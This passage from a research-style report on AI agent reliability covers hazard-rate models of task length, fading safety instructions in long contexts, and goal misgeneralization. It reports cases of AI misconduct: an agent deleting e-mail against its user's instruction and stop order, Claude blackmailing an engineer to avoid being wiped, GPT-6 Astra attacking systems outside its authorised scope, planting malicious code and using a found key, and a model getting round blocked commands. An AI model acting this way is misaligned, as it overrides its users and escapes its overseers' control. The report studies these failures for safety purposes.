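$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

When $k = 1$, this is Ord's original model, with a constant hazard rate. When $k$ is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a machine that wears out, and when $k$ is below 1, it falls. Hamilton's estimate of $k$ was below 1 for every AI model, and Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because the estimates were so consistent. They cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for human testers is about 0.37. Each time the length already completed doubles, the hazard drops by about a quarter if $k = 0.6$ and by about a third if $k = 0.37$.

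The table works through the case of an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| | Constant hazard ($k=1$) | AI agents ($k=0.6$) | Humans ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Success on a 100-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower $k$ means that an agent does better at tasks beyond its horizon and worse at tasks well within it. The agent's chance of success on a 40-hour task is more than three times what the simple formula gives, and on a 100-hour task it is about 60 times as high. This weakens the sceptical argument that compounding errors make long plans fail, but it helps a sceptic who doubts that agents can do short tasks dependably.

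The short end of the table is much less reliable than the long end. No professional has a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds in any useful sense, so the Weibull curve must be wrong somewhere in the extremes. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long, which would make this agent's around 10 minutes. Ord leans towards the Weibull on general grounds, but his main conclusion is that 99% horizons are very uncertain. METR doesn't publish them because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

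This uncertainty affects forecasts. If horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about two years after the 50% horizon when the hazard is constant, but nearly three and a half years after when $k$ is 0.6. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% ones. Even if they do, the lag depends on a part of the curve that hardly anyone has measured.

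### Do agents get safer as they go, or are some tasks just easier?

A falling hazard could mean that agents settle into a task and make fewer mistakes, or that they repair the mistakes they make. It could also come from mixing easy tasks with hard ones, as Ord noted in his first paper. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing at each step on half of its tasks and no chance of failing on the other half. At the first step, its overall hazard is 5%. After 50 steps, almost every run on the hard tasks has failed, so nearly all the remaining runs are on easy tasks and the hazard is about 0.05%, even though the agent hasn't improved.

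The October 2026 reanalysis by the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian supports the second explanation, at least in part. Their data covered 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If each run had succeeded or failed independently, with the chance of success that METR's kind of curve gives for a task of that length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Many failures that look like random errors somewhere along a task therefore happen because the agent can't do that particular task, in line with the one-third pattern METR found for GPT-5.

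Nguyen and Fithian also dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

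Simple compounding of errors does not easily explain the flat stretch. If a model succeeds on 80% of two-minute tasks and its risk of failure per minute is constant, it should succeed on only 3.5% of 30-minute tasks, because it has to get through 15 two-minute periods in a row without failing. But two-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally difficult for AI systems. The most likely reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps it takes an agent. A task may take a person half an hour because there is a lot to read or type, which a model can do in very few steps.

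Compounding still plays some part, because success falls with task length over the whole range, and some of that fall must come from the greater number of things that can go wrong. But tasks that take people longer also involve harder ideas, vaguer goals and more to keep track of, and a time horizon can't separate the effects of these from the effect of accumulated slips. A sceptic who cites falling success on longer tasks as proof that errors compound is assuming that accumulated slips cause the fall.

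### Where time horizons stand

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. Growth did speed up, and METR's January 2026 note put it at about sixfold over the previous nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a separate statistical analysis, estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1.

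The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Both results can hold because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. The human times are uncertain enough for such errors to matter. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four attempts per task, and that for 29% of the tasks it had no valid timing and used an expert's figure instead.

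The choice of curve matters less. METR (2026) estimated in a March research note that capping the length of tasks longer than eight hours, to remove their effect, would lower 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. It also estimated that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, though with wide uncertainty.

By May 2026 the tests could no longer reliably measure the best agents. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, the longest of which take people about 30 hours. An agent that succeeds on nearly everything in the test could have a horizon of 20 hours or 100. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for longer tasks, since there may be another flat stretch or a steep one. The figures for 40 and 100 hours in the table above are therefore extrapolations, whichever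 curve is used.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The Newsroom America article gives the doubling time in the earlier plot as four months.

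Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving here too. A year earlier, METR rated their evaluation designs as clearly below the bar, while newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach what it calls "borderline above the bar". (Apparently a design can reach that level without METR wanting to use it.) METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because no program can mark the answers.

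### Long tasks in real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, found that OpenAI's models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original set, which are easier to do and to check. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

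In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from data of this kind that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do. At 80% reliability, he puts the horizon implied by benchmarks at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. The benchmark figures are extrapolated from a different index of AI capability, so the comparison is between real work and one forecast of METR's results, not METR's measurements. The direction of the gap agrees with OpenAI's own account, but its size is doubtful.

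An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, which is one of the objections Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of the jobs that employees hand over are impossible, because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. To succeed on 80% of all jobs, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. This alone cuts the 80% horizon to about a quarter of its length if the hazard is constant, and to about a ninth if $k = 0.6$.

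Simple compounding fits OpenAI's figures poorly. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of roughly 12 minutes for the company's internal work. With a constant hazard, an agent with that horizon would complete about 4% of three-hour tasks. If the 46% success rate describes roughly the same models, success falls far more slowly with task length than $(1-e)^n$ predicts. These agents fail a fair number of very short jobs and still finish nearly half of the long ones. They are unreliable, but this doesn't rule out long plans as the sceptics' formula would.

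### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

When an agent can repair its errors, it matters a great deal whether one mistake makes another more likely. This makes no difference when a single error ruins the task, because nothing the agent does afterwards can change the outcome.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named some of the words at every turn and asked for a running total of their numbers. Even models that were almost perfect on the first turn got worse on later turns. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier part of the conversation to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more mistakes it contained, the more the model made on later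 turns, so the decline was not due only to the length of the text. This effect also appeared in larger models, but it was largely absent in models that reasoned at length before each answer.

A natural explanation is that a language model learns to continue text the way it began, and a record full of errors looks like the work of someone who makes errors. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a related problem in more ordinary use. When they took complete instructions and revealed them a piece at a time over several messages, average performance across 15 models and six kinds of task fell by 39%. The models tended to guess at an answer before they had all the information and then build on the guess.

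Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the result for reasoning models suggests that later models are less prone to this problem. Neither experiment contradicts the falling hazard in METR's data, because METR's agents can run their code, read the error message and try again, whereas a model keeping a running total gets no sign that it has made a mistake. Errors lead to more errors mainly when nothing outside the model corrects it. Safety rules often lack such correction, because an agent that breaks one without noticing gets no error message.

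### Safety rules that fade or disappear

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run fills the window, the surrounding software drops the oldest text or replaces it with a summary, and an instruction from the start of the run can be lost. Even an instruction that survives makes up a smaller and smaller share of what the model reads.

A prohibition is probably easier to lose this way than a goal. An agent sorting an inbox is reminded of its goal all the time by the messages it has sorted and the ones still waiting, and any summary of its progress will mention them. But the rule "ask before deleting" leaves no trace in the record until something comes up for deletion, so a summary of the work so far can omit the rule and still look complete.

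In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described asking OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her e-mail and suggest what to delete or archive, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. On her real one, the agent began deleting messages without asking and carried on when she told it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to the computer it was working on. By her account, the inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation, and her instruction was lost. Her diagnosis fits the sequence of events, and the agent could evidently still handle e-mail after losing the instruction.

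Safety training can also weaken over a long exchange, even when no specific instruction is involved. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

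Later measurements show a less regular pattern than steady decay. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful and harmless tasks along with varying amounts of other text. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate on harmful tasks had fallen from about 80% to about 10%, while GPT-4.1-nano's had risen from about 5% to about 40%. Task performance also fell sharply, by more than half in some models at 100,000 tokens, although the developers advertised context windows of a million tokens or more.

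Long contexts disrupted both skills and refusals, which gives some support to the symmetry claim. But skill always fell, whereas refusals rose in some models and fell in others. A rise in refusals doesn't show that a model has become safer, since a confused agent may also decline harmless requests. The fall in Grok 4 Fast's refusals is more worrying, though an agent that agrees to harmful tasks is less dangerous if it can no longer complete them.

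These results also affect what a short safety test can show about longer runs. If an agent breaks a rule in one of every thousand one-hour runs and the hazard is constant, the chance of a violation in a 100-hour run is about 10%. If the hazard falls as it does for failures on METR's tasks, with $k = 0.6$, the chance is under 2%. If it rises because instructions fade, with $k = 1.5$, the chance is 63%. METR's data can't show which of these is right, since its tasks measure skill, but OpenAI's acknowledgement and the e-mail case both suggest that the hazard rises for some safety rules. A developer who tests agents for an hour and deploys them for a week has little basis for assuming that it doesn't.

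Developers can avoid relying on the agent's memory by having the software repeat an important rule after every summary, or by taking the decision away from the model altogether. For example, if the mail program won't delete anything until its owner clicks a button, the safeguard works even when the agent forgets to ask.

### The same error rate with and without repair

Suppose now that the symmetry claim is exactly right about rates, so that an agent makes a mistake in its work at 0.1% of steps and breaks a safety rule at 0.1% of steps, independently each time. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that it makes no mistake in its work is

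$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If the agent catches and fixes nine mistakes out of ten, the rate of lasting mistakes falls from 0.1% to 0.01% per step, and its chance of completing the task rises to $0.9999^{1000}$, or 90%. If it also breaks the safety rule at a rate of 0.1% per step, its chance of breaking the rule at least once is $1 - 0.37$, or 63%. Noticing a violation afterwards doesn't lower this chance if the violation can't be undone.

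The gap exists because violations are harder to repair than mistakes, so it closes wherever people can repair both equally easily. An agent that deletes the wrong file does little harm if there is a backup. People can reverse an unauthorised change to a program if nobody has used the new version, and a bank may be able to recall a payment on the same day. If the agent or its overseers catch and reverse nine violations out of ten before they do harm, the chance of a lasting one is about 10%, the same as the chance of failing at the work. Yue's case falls somewhere between repairable and permanent, since mail services often keep deleted messages for a while. The harm would have been permanent if the agent had sent private messages to strangers.

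Violations that release information are the hardest to undo. If a model reveals a password, the owner can change it, but nobody can withdraw a medical record from the people who have read it. Physical harm is equally final. The useful safeguard against both is a delay before the action takes effect. For example, holding outgoing messages for an hour makes it possible to cancel them, provided that somebody checks them in that time.

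Mistakes in ordinary work can also be impossible to undo. A trading agent that buys the wrong shares may have to sell them at a loss, and an agent that controls a chemical plant may not get a second attempt. In such work, errors compound for capability just as they do for safety, and the agent's chance of getting through 1,000 steps stays at 37%. The symmetry between capability and safety therefore holds when both kinds of error can be undone, or when neither can. It fails in the very common case of an agent that can test and restore the files it works with but can also send out things it can't take back.

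A harmful plan may contain both sorts of step. Suppose an agent has to take 950 steps in private, where it can fix nine out of ten mistakes, and 50 in view of people who would stop it at the first mistake. If it makes mistakes on 0.1% of both kinds of step, the whole plan succeeds 87% of the time. If the watched steps are harder and go wrong 1% of the time, the plan succeeds 55% of the time, and at 5% it succeeds only 7% of the time. The buildup of errors protects against such a plan mainly through the watched steps, so the number and difficulty of those steps matter far more than the plan's total length.

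## Failures in situations unlike training

All of these estimates assume that an agent's error rate in testing still applies in use. That assumption is safe only while the work resembles what the model met in training. An agent trained on office files may be deployed on a hospital's network, or given a tool that didn't exist when its training ended, and it may then behave differently even though nobody tried to make it fail. With this kind of brittleness, it matters a great deal whether skills and safety behaviors fail in the same situations, because an agent that keeps its skills but loses its restraint can do more harm than one that loses both.

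### Several rules can fit the same examples

Training changes a model only where it corrects the model's output. Suppose a developer shows an assistant thousands of chats in which someone asks for help breaking into an account, and rewards it for refusing. The assistant could learn the rule "never get into an account without the owner's consent" or the rule "refuse when a person in a chat asks for help with hacking". Both rules produce a refusal in every chat, so the developer can't tell from the scores which one the model has learned. The difference matters when the model works as an agent, finds a colleague's password in a file and could finish its task sooner by using it. The first rule forbids using the password, but the second doesn't apply because nobody has asked for help with hacking.

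In the notation from the start of the report, training lowers the average of $p$ over $D$, the situations in the training data. Two rules can have the same average over $D$ but very different averages over $D'$, the situations the model meets later. Which rule the model learns then depends on other things, such as which features of the examples are easiest to pick up and what the model has already learned. In May 2026, Anthropic demonstrated the influence of earlier learning by training models on documents describing how they should behave, then giving them the usual alignment training on examples. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

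Skills have the same problem. A model trained to detect pneumonia from X-rays may instead learn to recognise the scanner at the hospital with the sickest patients, and so do badly at other hospitals. Even a change of wording can hurt performance, as when Rabanser and colleagues paraphrased their agents' instructions. So this mechanism alone is no reason to expect safety behaviors to be more brittle than skills. Any difference has to come from what the training examples cover and what happens after the model makes a mistake.

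### Keeping the skill and losing the aim

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Vladimir Mikulik proposed measuring robustness along two dimensions instead of one. When a system enters a new situation, its capabilities may or may not carry over, and the same is true of its objective. For example, an agent might learn to cut a company's computing bill by switching off idle machines. If it could switch off only idle machines in training, "switch off what nobody needs" and "make the bill as small as possible" would have the same result. The two goals would lead to different actions once a new employer gave it control of every machine.

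| | The intended aim carries over | The intended aim does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Skills carry over | It switches off the idle machines | It efficiently switches off the backup servers too |
| Skills do not carry over | It looks for idle machines and gets the commands wrong | It issues commands that achieve nothing |

If the agent's aim has already failed, the company is better off if the agent can't use the new system at all. Making an agent's skills more robust without doing the same for its aims can therefore make it more dangerous.

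Some simple arithmetic shows what this means for the symmetry claim. Let $c$ be the chance that an agent's skills survive a change of setting and $a$ the chance that its aim does. If the two are independent, the chance that it competently pursues the wrong aim is

$$c(1-a).$$

Suppose skills and aims are equally brittle, each surviving with probability $s$. If they fail independently, the chance that skills survive while aims fail, which is the dangerous combination, is $s(1-s)$. This is 25% when $s$ is 50%, 9% when $s$ is 90% and 1% when $s$ is 99%. If they always fail together, the chance is zero for any $s$. The symmetry claim is only that the failure rates are equal, so it does not rule out the danger. A sceptic who argues that unreliability will protect us needs the stronger claim that an agent whose aim fails in a situation will usually be incompetent in that same situation.

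Losing both skill and aim is also safer only when incompetence is harmless. A driverless car that can no longer drive competently is dangerous on a motorway whatever its goal. It can be hard to tell whether a failure was one of skill or of aim, and a later section covers this problem.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments designed to produce the dangerous combination, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game whose levels are generated by a program. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else.

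In training, the coin always lay at the far right of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places and changed nothing else. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles as well as before, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which had always led to the coin. An attraction to the wall could have produced the same behavior, but further tests favored the first explanation.

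The reward was correct throughout. It went to the coin and never to the wall, so the fault lay in the range of examples. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as getting low reward in a new environment while still acting capably towards some other goal. To make this precise, they compare two probabilities for an agent's path $\tau$ through the environment. One, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, averages over agents that pursue all sorts of goals. The other, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, averages over fixed patterns of behavior that pursue none. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low and, on average over the agent's paths,

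$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

An agent that clears every obstacle and ignores the coin meets both conditions, while one that gets stuck at the first wall probably fails the second. The researchers could compute these quantities only in a small grid world. In larger environments, an observer has to judge whether the behavior looks purposeful.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of the level, and its agent then found coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a method in which the agent keeps learning in the new levels without any reward information there.

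In another game, a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to head for that corner. It kept using location as a guide until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large region. Another agent, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow color where a person might have expected it to follow shape. In a third game, an agent was rewarded for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though it had no use for the extras.

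The experiments used small networks in toy worlds, and the researchers built in the misleading coincidences on purpose. They show that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, but not how often this happens by accident. They also show that varied training helps when the right feature varies. CoinRun's thousands of different layouts gave the agent robust skills but did not teach it that the coin mattered.

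### Bad conduct that spreads too far

Large language models can show the reverse problem, in which training on a narrow task changes their behavior in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of answering programming requests with insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it open questions about other subjects. On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for AI enslaving humans, while the original model gave none.

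This result is partly explained by a control experiment in which the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on the same code then had no such effect. The harm came from what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it. The forum post *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* generalises this idea, proposing that the model infers from its training examples what sort of character it is supposed to be and then plays that character everywhere. The post draws on experiments by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which models trained to exploit flaws in the grading of harmless tasks, such as writing poems, went on to fantasise about establishing dictatorships. It also cites a finding by Anthropic that telling the model during training that the bad examples are bad can stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other situations.

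So conduct can generalize beyond the training examples. Six thousand examples of one bad habit changed how GPT-4o talked about politics and philosophy. The model remained fluent and knowledgeable, which counts against the stronger claim that the sceptic needs. But about four in five of its answers to those selected questions were still acceptable, and a model that says something appalling in one conversation and not the next is far from pursuing a plan. The result also suggests that good conduct might spread as widely if the examples taught the model the right things about itself.

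### From chat to tools

Anthropic has tested this idea on its own models, following an embarrassing result in 2025. Its researchers had placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent that handles a company's e-mail learns that an employee named Kyle is about to have the agent wiped and that he is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, Anthropic's newest family at the time, tried to blackmail him.

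*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces Claude's behavior mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. The researchers suggest that when Claude was placed in an agent's situation, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as it had learned to from science fiction. In support, they found that Claude misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Claude's skills had no such gap, since it read the e-mails, saw the connection and wrote an effective threat.

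The researchers tried the obvious remedy, which was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehavior in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
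| The same, with the assistant also reasoning about its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the last row's training examples, the assistant only advises a person who is tempted to break a rule. It takes no actions and faces no dilemma itself, yet this training matched the effect of 28 times as much training on cases resembling the test. The effect depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), misbehavior went back up to 19%.

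Training on near copies of the test scenarios also gave misleading results, because it lowered the score on those scenarios but not on separate, broader audits. Anthropic had used such examples to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached a blackmail rate near zero. Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, a difference the blackmail test alone would not have shown.

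Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. As with the coin, it also helped to vary a feature that had been constant. Adding descriptions of tools to the chat examples produced a small but significant improvement, even though the assistant never needed the tools.

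Some evidence suggests that such fixes also transfer for other failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But people had already identified all ten problems and learned to measure them.

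Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, gave a gloomier assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is making a general judgment about many training efforts, whereas Kutasov and colleagues describe in detail the methods that worked best. The two accounts are compatible, since the experiments that produced the 1% figure also include a version that left misbehavior at 15% and another that improved little beyond the test. Nobody can yet predict how well training on a given dataset will work. Kutasov and colleagues concede that they don't fully understand why their methods work, that they tested mostly on small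 and medium-sized models, and that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would do something catastrophic.

### A test of keeping within scope

OpenAI has looked for transfer in a more technical setting, starting from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model tries to break into a target system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Problems of this kind were central to an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI models overstepped their task and affected systems at the AI company Hugging Face. For its test, OpenAI hid a second flag in the systems that run the exercise, outside the authorised target and much easier to reach. A well-behaved model should leave the second flag alone, however often it fails at the original problem.

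OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and that Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts Sol's rate at 55.4% when it reasoned for as long as possible, and Astra's again at zero. Astra also solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of its attempts. Both models ran without their usual safeguards.

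This is evidence of transfer only if OpenAI didn't train for it. According to the card, Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in many other tasks but included nothing built to resemble this test. OpenAI also wrote two tests after the training had finished. In one, a second model blocks a command from the agent as unsafe. Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. The other test puts ordinary obstacles in the agent's way, such as a message denying access to a file. Sol looked for a way round these in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

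The card describes the zeros as some evidence of generalization, but says that the test with the second flag, which covers two planted services in one type of exercise, reveals little about other tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, demonstrated this by giving Astra a very hard simulated hacking exercise with an internet connection that appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to get the project's developers to accept it.

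A model can thus go out of scope 0% of the time on one test and 12% of the time on another that most people would call similar. The instructions for the AISI exercise didn't specify whether the internet was allowed. When the researchers ruled it out more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 in 500. Much of the problem was therefore how Astra filled a gap in its instructions, and new situations tend to contain such gaps. Yet in a group of runs selected as likely to lead to an attack, Astra considered the scope of the exercise in its written reasoning every time. It often asked for permission, and sometimes went ahead after getting only an automated reply.

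The results were milder on more ordinary work. OpenAI used the simulation method described earlier to replay 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with each model. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehavior and 73 of Sol's. In one of the 34, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it found a secret key in a running service and used it to read messages. Although Astra improved on Sol overall, it searched for credentials more often.

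### Skills in unfamiliar games

It is hard to test whether skills carry over better than this, because developers train models on so much that little is new to them. ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to get around this problem with turn-based games that have no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules, and even the goal, by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, it reported that the leading models scored under 1%.

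By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, used for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The other setup uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. He gives Claude Fable 5.2's score in the standard setup as 79%.

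| | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | under 1% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | |

This benchmark no longer supports the argument that AI systems fail in unfamiliar settings. In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels, so it did not rely on brute force.

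Yet the gap between the columns is itself a failure to carry over, because the model and the games are the same and only the way of remembering has changed. At one of the lower settings for reasoning effort, ARC Prize measured 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the other. A skill that looks reliable in the setup its developer built may be much weaker in someone else's. How much this would hinder a harmful plan depends on where the agent acts. An agent that had copied itself to a stolen server might have to work without its usual software, while one that misbehaved inside its normal workplace would still have it.

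ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test very unfamiliar situations. The scored games aren't public, but similar ones have been since March, so developers have been able to practise on those. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### Which carries over further

Alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether AI systems' capabilities or their aims will hold up better as the systems move further from their training. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in separate essays in 2022 that capabilities will, mainly because an agent gets feedback on its beliefs that it doesn't get on its aims. An agent with a false belief about how a lock works will fail to open it, and can learn from that. Questions about the world have one right answer, and failures like this keep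 correcting the agent's beliefs towards it, in new situations as well as old ones. An agent that wants the wrong thing and gets it receives no such correction, and many different aims are equally consistent with good behavior in training. A general ability to solve problems would therefore extend to new fields, but the agent's good conduct might not.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, defends the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He points out that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Most people who can tell that a bridge has collapsed could not build one. Models also learn a great deal about what people value from pre-training text, so developers need little further data to train a model that judges behavior much as people would. Skill in a new field, by contrast, takes practice and experiments in that field. On this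 view, an AI would know that a plan was unacceptable well before it could carry the plan out.

The coin experiments and ARC-AGI-3 both fit Soares and Yudkowsky's account. In one maze game with moving guards, Astra had extra tools and wrote a program to compare its predictions with what it saw, so a wrong belief about the guards would have shown up within a few moves. In the AISI exercise, Astra had no similar check on its aims. Whether or not its malicious contribution to the open-source project worked, the result would not have taught it that it shouldn't be there.

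But the argument from feedback shows only that many wrong aims are possible, not how likely training is to produce one. The agent in CoinRun started with no knowledge, so moving right was as natural an aim for it as getting coins, whereas a language model starts with a detailed understanding of human concerns. Three million tokens of good advice changed what an agent did with its own tools, just as Millidge would predict. That result would be very hard to explain if the model's aims were undetermined in each new situation. People can also supply feedback that the world doesn't. Astra's training penalised unauthorised actions across many tasks, and the effect carried over to a test that OpenAI says it had not trained for.

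Millidge's argument also has a weak point, which is the step from knowing what people want to acting on it. Astra's reasoning included the question of scope, but it still attacked outside targets. Emergent misalignment is also a problem for the argument, because training GPT-4o on insecure code presumably didn't reduce its knowledge of human values. Values are easy both to learn and to dislodge if a few million tokens can improve a model's conduct and a few thousand bad examples can spoil it.

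A fair comparison would apply the same change of setting to both and measure how much each gets worse, but few studies have done this. Choi and Kwon's multiple-choice test, described at the start of the report, is one that did, and the safety answers suffered more. The scores of Sol and Astra can't settle the question, because there is no common scale for winning a game and leaving a flag alone. Astra improved on both at once, so progress in one doesn't have to make the other worse.

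In the cases of serious misconduct, however, the agents remained competent, as when Claude blackmailed Kyle and Astra planted malicious code. This is partly a selection effect, since bungled attempts attract less attention, but 60 attacks in 499 runs is too many to dismiss as selection. On present evidence, alignment can carry over to very different situations with the right training, as Millidge expects. Where alignment does fail, skills often survive, as Soares and Yudkowsky feared. There is little support for the sceptic's stronger claim that the two fail together. All of this evidence comes from systems that people can still test and correct, while Soares and Yudkowsky's essays are mainly about systems that people can't.

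### When the model recognises the test

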